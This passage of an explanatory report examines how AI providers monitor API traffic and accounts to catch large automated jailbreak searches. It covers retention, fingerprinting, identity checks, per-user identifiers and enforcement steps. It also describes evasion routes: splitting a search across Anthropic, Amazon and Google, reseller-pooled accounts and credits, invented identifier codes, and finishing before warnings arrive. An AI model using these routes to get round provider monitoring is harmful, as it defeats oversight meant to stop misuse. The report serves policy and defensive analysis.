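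Google has since described a method closer to the fingerprinting in Blacklight, the image-query detector. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google Cloud may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, turn them into "anonymized shingles" and analyse usage patterns. In computing, shingles are short overlapping runs of text, and two documents that share many of them are probably similar. Google doesn't say whether it compares shingles across customers, and gives no detection rates. But the description is evidence that a large provider has at least prepared to compare queries with each other.

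Even under zero retention, one Anthropic feature briefly keeps cryptographic hashes of a customer's request to compare with the next request. The feature is meant to help developers diagnose caching, which reuses earlier computation, and is not a safety measure. But it suggests that a provider could store hashes for safety, if its customers agreed, without breaking the usual promise not to keep their text.

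### Who the customer is

An account record contains a name but doesn't prove that the name is real. Okta, a company that sells log-in software, investigated the grey market for AI accounts in 2026. According to Okta, Anthropic announced in April that it would verify some new accounts through Persona, a company that asks for a government identity document and a live selfie.

If Anthropic required this check for every account, an attacker seeking 22,000 accounts would need thousands of people to pass it or a great many convincing forgeries. Okta reports the check only for "some" new accounts and does not specify which, so it is unclear how often an attacker would face it.

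Identity checks by the developer also may not cover customers who buy through a cloud company. Okta found a reseller that advertised pooling cloud accounts to use the $100 credit Amazon gave new customers. At the price in UK AISI's test against Anthropic, $100 would pay for 200,000 queries, so credits from four accounts would cover the whole $330 search. The reseller charged its customers 5% to 15% of the official price, so the same search would cost them between $17 and $50.

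Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys at sign-up. Passkeys are log-in credentials tied to a device, which makes accounts hard to create in bulk, though Okta accepts that they won't stop a determined person from opening one account. Okta, which sells the product it recommends, has not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That is weak evidence, because fraudsters have little reason to defeat passkeys while most services don't require them.

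Providers can also use an account's age and organisation when restricting use. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction on editing earlier parts of a conversation, which Anthropic introduced to hinder distillation. For several models, the restriction covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the highest concentration of abuse among new accounts. A related check, on who can reuse a model's reasoning, automatically links accounts that belong to the same organisation at Anthropic, Amazon or Google.

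That is a documented form of account linkage, but it relies on customers declaring that their accounts belong together, which an attacker would avoid doing. Anthropic describes no automatic link between, say, an Amazon organisation and a Google one.

### One key, thousands of people

Suppose a business's product sends a million queries a day under one key, and the classifier flags 0.05% of them, or 500. If one user then runs a search that sends 10,000 queries in a day, and the classifier flags one in ten, the product's daily total rises to 1,500 flags.

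The provider can see that the number has tripled, but without further information it can't easily tell whether one person is responsible or a thousand people have started asking about something in the news. It can write to the business and wait, or restrict the whole product.

OpenAI's safety identifier, a scrambled code for each end user, is meant to solve this problem. In the example, OpenAI would see 1,000 flags on one code and a total of 500 on the other users' codes. OpenAI tells developers that the identifier makes one user's misuse less likely to disrupt access for everyone else.

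The identifier is optional, though, and the business chooses its value. OpenAI accepts a session code for visitors who haven't logged in, so a user might get a new code by starting a new session. A dishonest business could invent as many codes as it liked. If two honest businesses scrambled the same email address in the same way, the codes would match and OpenAI could in principle follow one person between products, but it does not claim to do this.

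OpenAI therefore also advises businesses to check their own users. It suggests requiring people to register, perhaps through an existing Google or LinkedIn account, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Businesses with zero retention have more of the responsibility, because OpenAI requires them to ensure that their users follow its rules.

### A search split among clouds

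Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell models that other companies developed. The company that runs the service, which isn't always the developer, generally holds the records.

Anthropic handles the data for its own API, Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services), and Claude in Microsoft's Foundry. Amazon holds the data for Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's model service. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps all Claude Fable traffic there for up to 30 days, may review it, and does not share it with Anthropic.

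AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing only flagged traffic from most OpenAI models, while Google Cloud logs every prompt and response from OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families.

| Seller | Claude Fable | OpenAI's latest models |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic keeps all traffic | OpenAI keeps all traffic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS keeps all traffic | AWS keeps flagged traffic |
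| Google Cloud | Google keeps all traffic | Google keeps all traffic |
| Microsoft | Anthropic keeps all traffic | Microsoft runs its own monitoring |

The table leaves out customers with special agreements. Providers may keep even less data for less capable models. AWS gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose traffic it does not retain, whatever the customer's settings. A monitor on Bedrock would then have to rely on flag counts or other records that contain no text.

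It isn't clear how much Anthropic can see on Google's cloud. Google Cloud's documentation requires customers to share Claude Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic tells them that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software runs there and only its findings leave, but neither company describes this arrangement.

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that this turned Amazon from a neutral broker into a "passthrough". Amazon now reviews the prompts and answers itself. This answers the objection, but Anthropic can no longer compare text from Amazon Bedrock with text from its own API.

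If an attacker split UK AISI's 660,000 queries equally among Anthropic, Amazon and Google, probably no one would hold the text of the whole search under the published terms. But each company would still have 220,000 queries, and 22,000 flags if the classifier flagged one in ten. Under the assumptions used earlier for sequential testing, a company needs about 32 queries from one account to raise an alarm. Any of the three that counted flags by account could therefore still detect a large search split this way.

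Splitting the search between providers would also let the attacker continue at Google after a ban at Amazon. Neither company would necessarily know that the same payment card had been used at the other. Without such links, a search of a few hundred queries spread over many accounts could look like a handful of unrelated flags rather than a pattern.

### What companies tell each other

Companies can share warnings without sharing customers' text. In early June 2026, an AWS policy allowed the company to share "classifier metrics" with the developers of the models it sold. A developer could use such metrics to see that flags were rising on Bedrock. The later version of the policy doesn't mention them, so it is uncertain whether the practice continues.

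The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Under such an agreement, companies can tell each other about a new jailbreak or a suspicious group of accounts. The agreement is not evidence that they exchange account details, or that they do so within the hours a search might take.

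Outside companies also send warnings. Okta reported the reseller to Anthropic and to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one of the reseller's sites but by 16 July had declined to act against another. Okta also told Amazon and Google about apparent abuse of their credits for start-ups.

A fingerprint of the queries might be the most useful thing for companies to share about a jailbreak search, since another company could check it against its own traffic without seeing the original text. None of the documents here describes companies exchanging such fingerprints.

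### From warning to ban

Google publishes the clearest sequence of enforcement steps. For the Gemini API, it may first email customers to ask about their use of the API, then limit access temporarily, then suspend it. As a last resort, it may permanently close access to the API and other Google services. Notices of suspension or closure include an appeal link.

AWS also begins by emailing the customer to ask for an explanation of the activity, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an outside summary, lists throttling, suspension and permanent termination among Anthropic's penalties.

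None of these descriptions includes a deadline for the provider, so an 11-hour search could be over before anyone expected a reply to an email. OpenAI's seven-day warning period has the same weakness. Temporary limits would slow the search in the meantime.

Amazon describes the analysis of stored traffic on Bedrock as "offline", meaning it happens separately from answering the request and might come minutes or weeks later. If a jailbreak surfaced six months after a search, Anthropic could in principle still look through its stored classifier scores for an account that had collected thousands of flags and then suddenly stopped. It would probably have deleted the unflagged queries by then.

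### Objections and the companies' replies

Businesses object most strongly to retention. Banks, hospitals and law firms may not be free to let a supplier's staff read some of the information they hold. Even if the supplier never looks at it, these businesses may have to notify their clients and rewrite contracts before the supplier can store it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that Anthropic's rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated. It also criticises Anthropic for deciding what counts as acceptable risk without any real public governance.

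Some customers looked for ways to block retention. InfoQ (2026) describes a published template that lets a company forbid retention across all its Amazon accounts, apart from approved exceptions. The company's requests to models that require retention then fail.

In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its data-logging requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but was "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic allows human review of the stored text only through a controlled route, such as after a flag, and records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter.

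That did not satisfy enough customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic suspended the rule for eligible customers less than three months after introducing it. They can use Claude Fable without retention until the new safeguards are ready, and on Bedrock this lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's live classifiers still check their traffic, but for now it does not keep the stored record that it had called essential. The risk is probably modest, since these customers are known organisations, unless someone steals their credentials.

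Providers can also ban innocent customers, and stronger privacy can make those bans harder to correct. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can't read the text behind an alert, so they can't tell on their own that it was a false positive. The customer has to investigate and then decide whether to hand over confidential text to support an appeal. An innocent business on Bedrock could lose access because nobody checks the inbox for its account's email address. A wrongful ban at Google could cause harm well beyond AI if the company also closed access to its other services.

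Identity checks raise similar problems. People may reasonably not want to give an AI company a selfie and a passport, and some don't have a suitable document. Indirect signs of identity can be less intrusive but also less fair. Okta reports that Anthropic developed a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, and planned to remove the system because it had found other methods. Any signal based on location will also flag honest people who live in that location.

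Security researchers face extra monitoring in return for permission to do sensitive work. On Google Cloud, the strict logging rules don't cover ordinary use of Claude Opus 4.7 and later, but when researchers use these models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Google has good reason to do this, because a researcher's stolen account would be unusually useful to an attacker. But a researcher studying an undisclosed flaw in a client's software may have promised not to let anyone else store the details.
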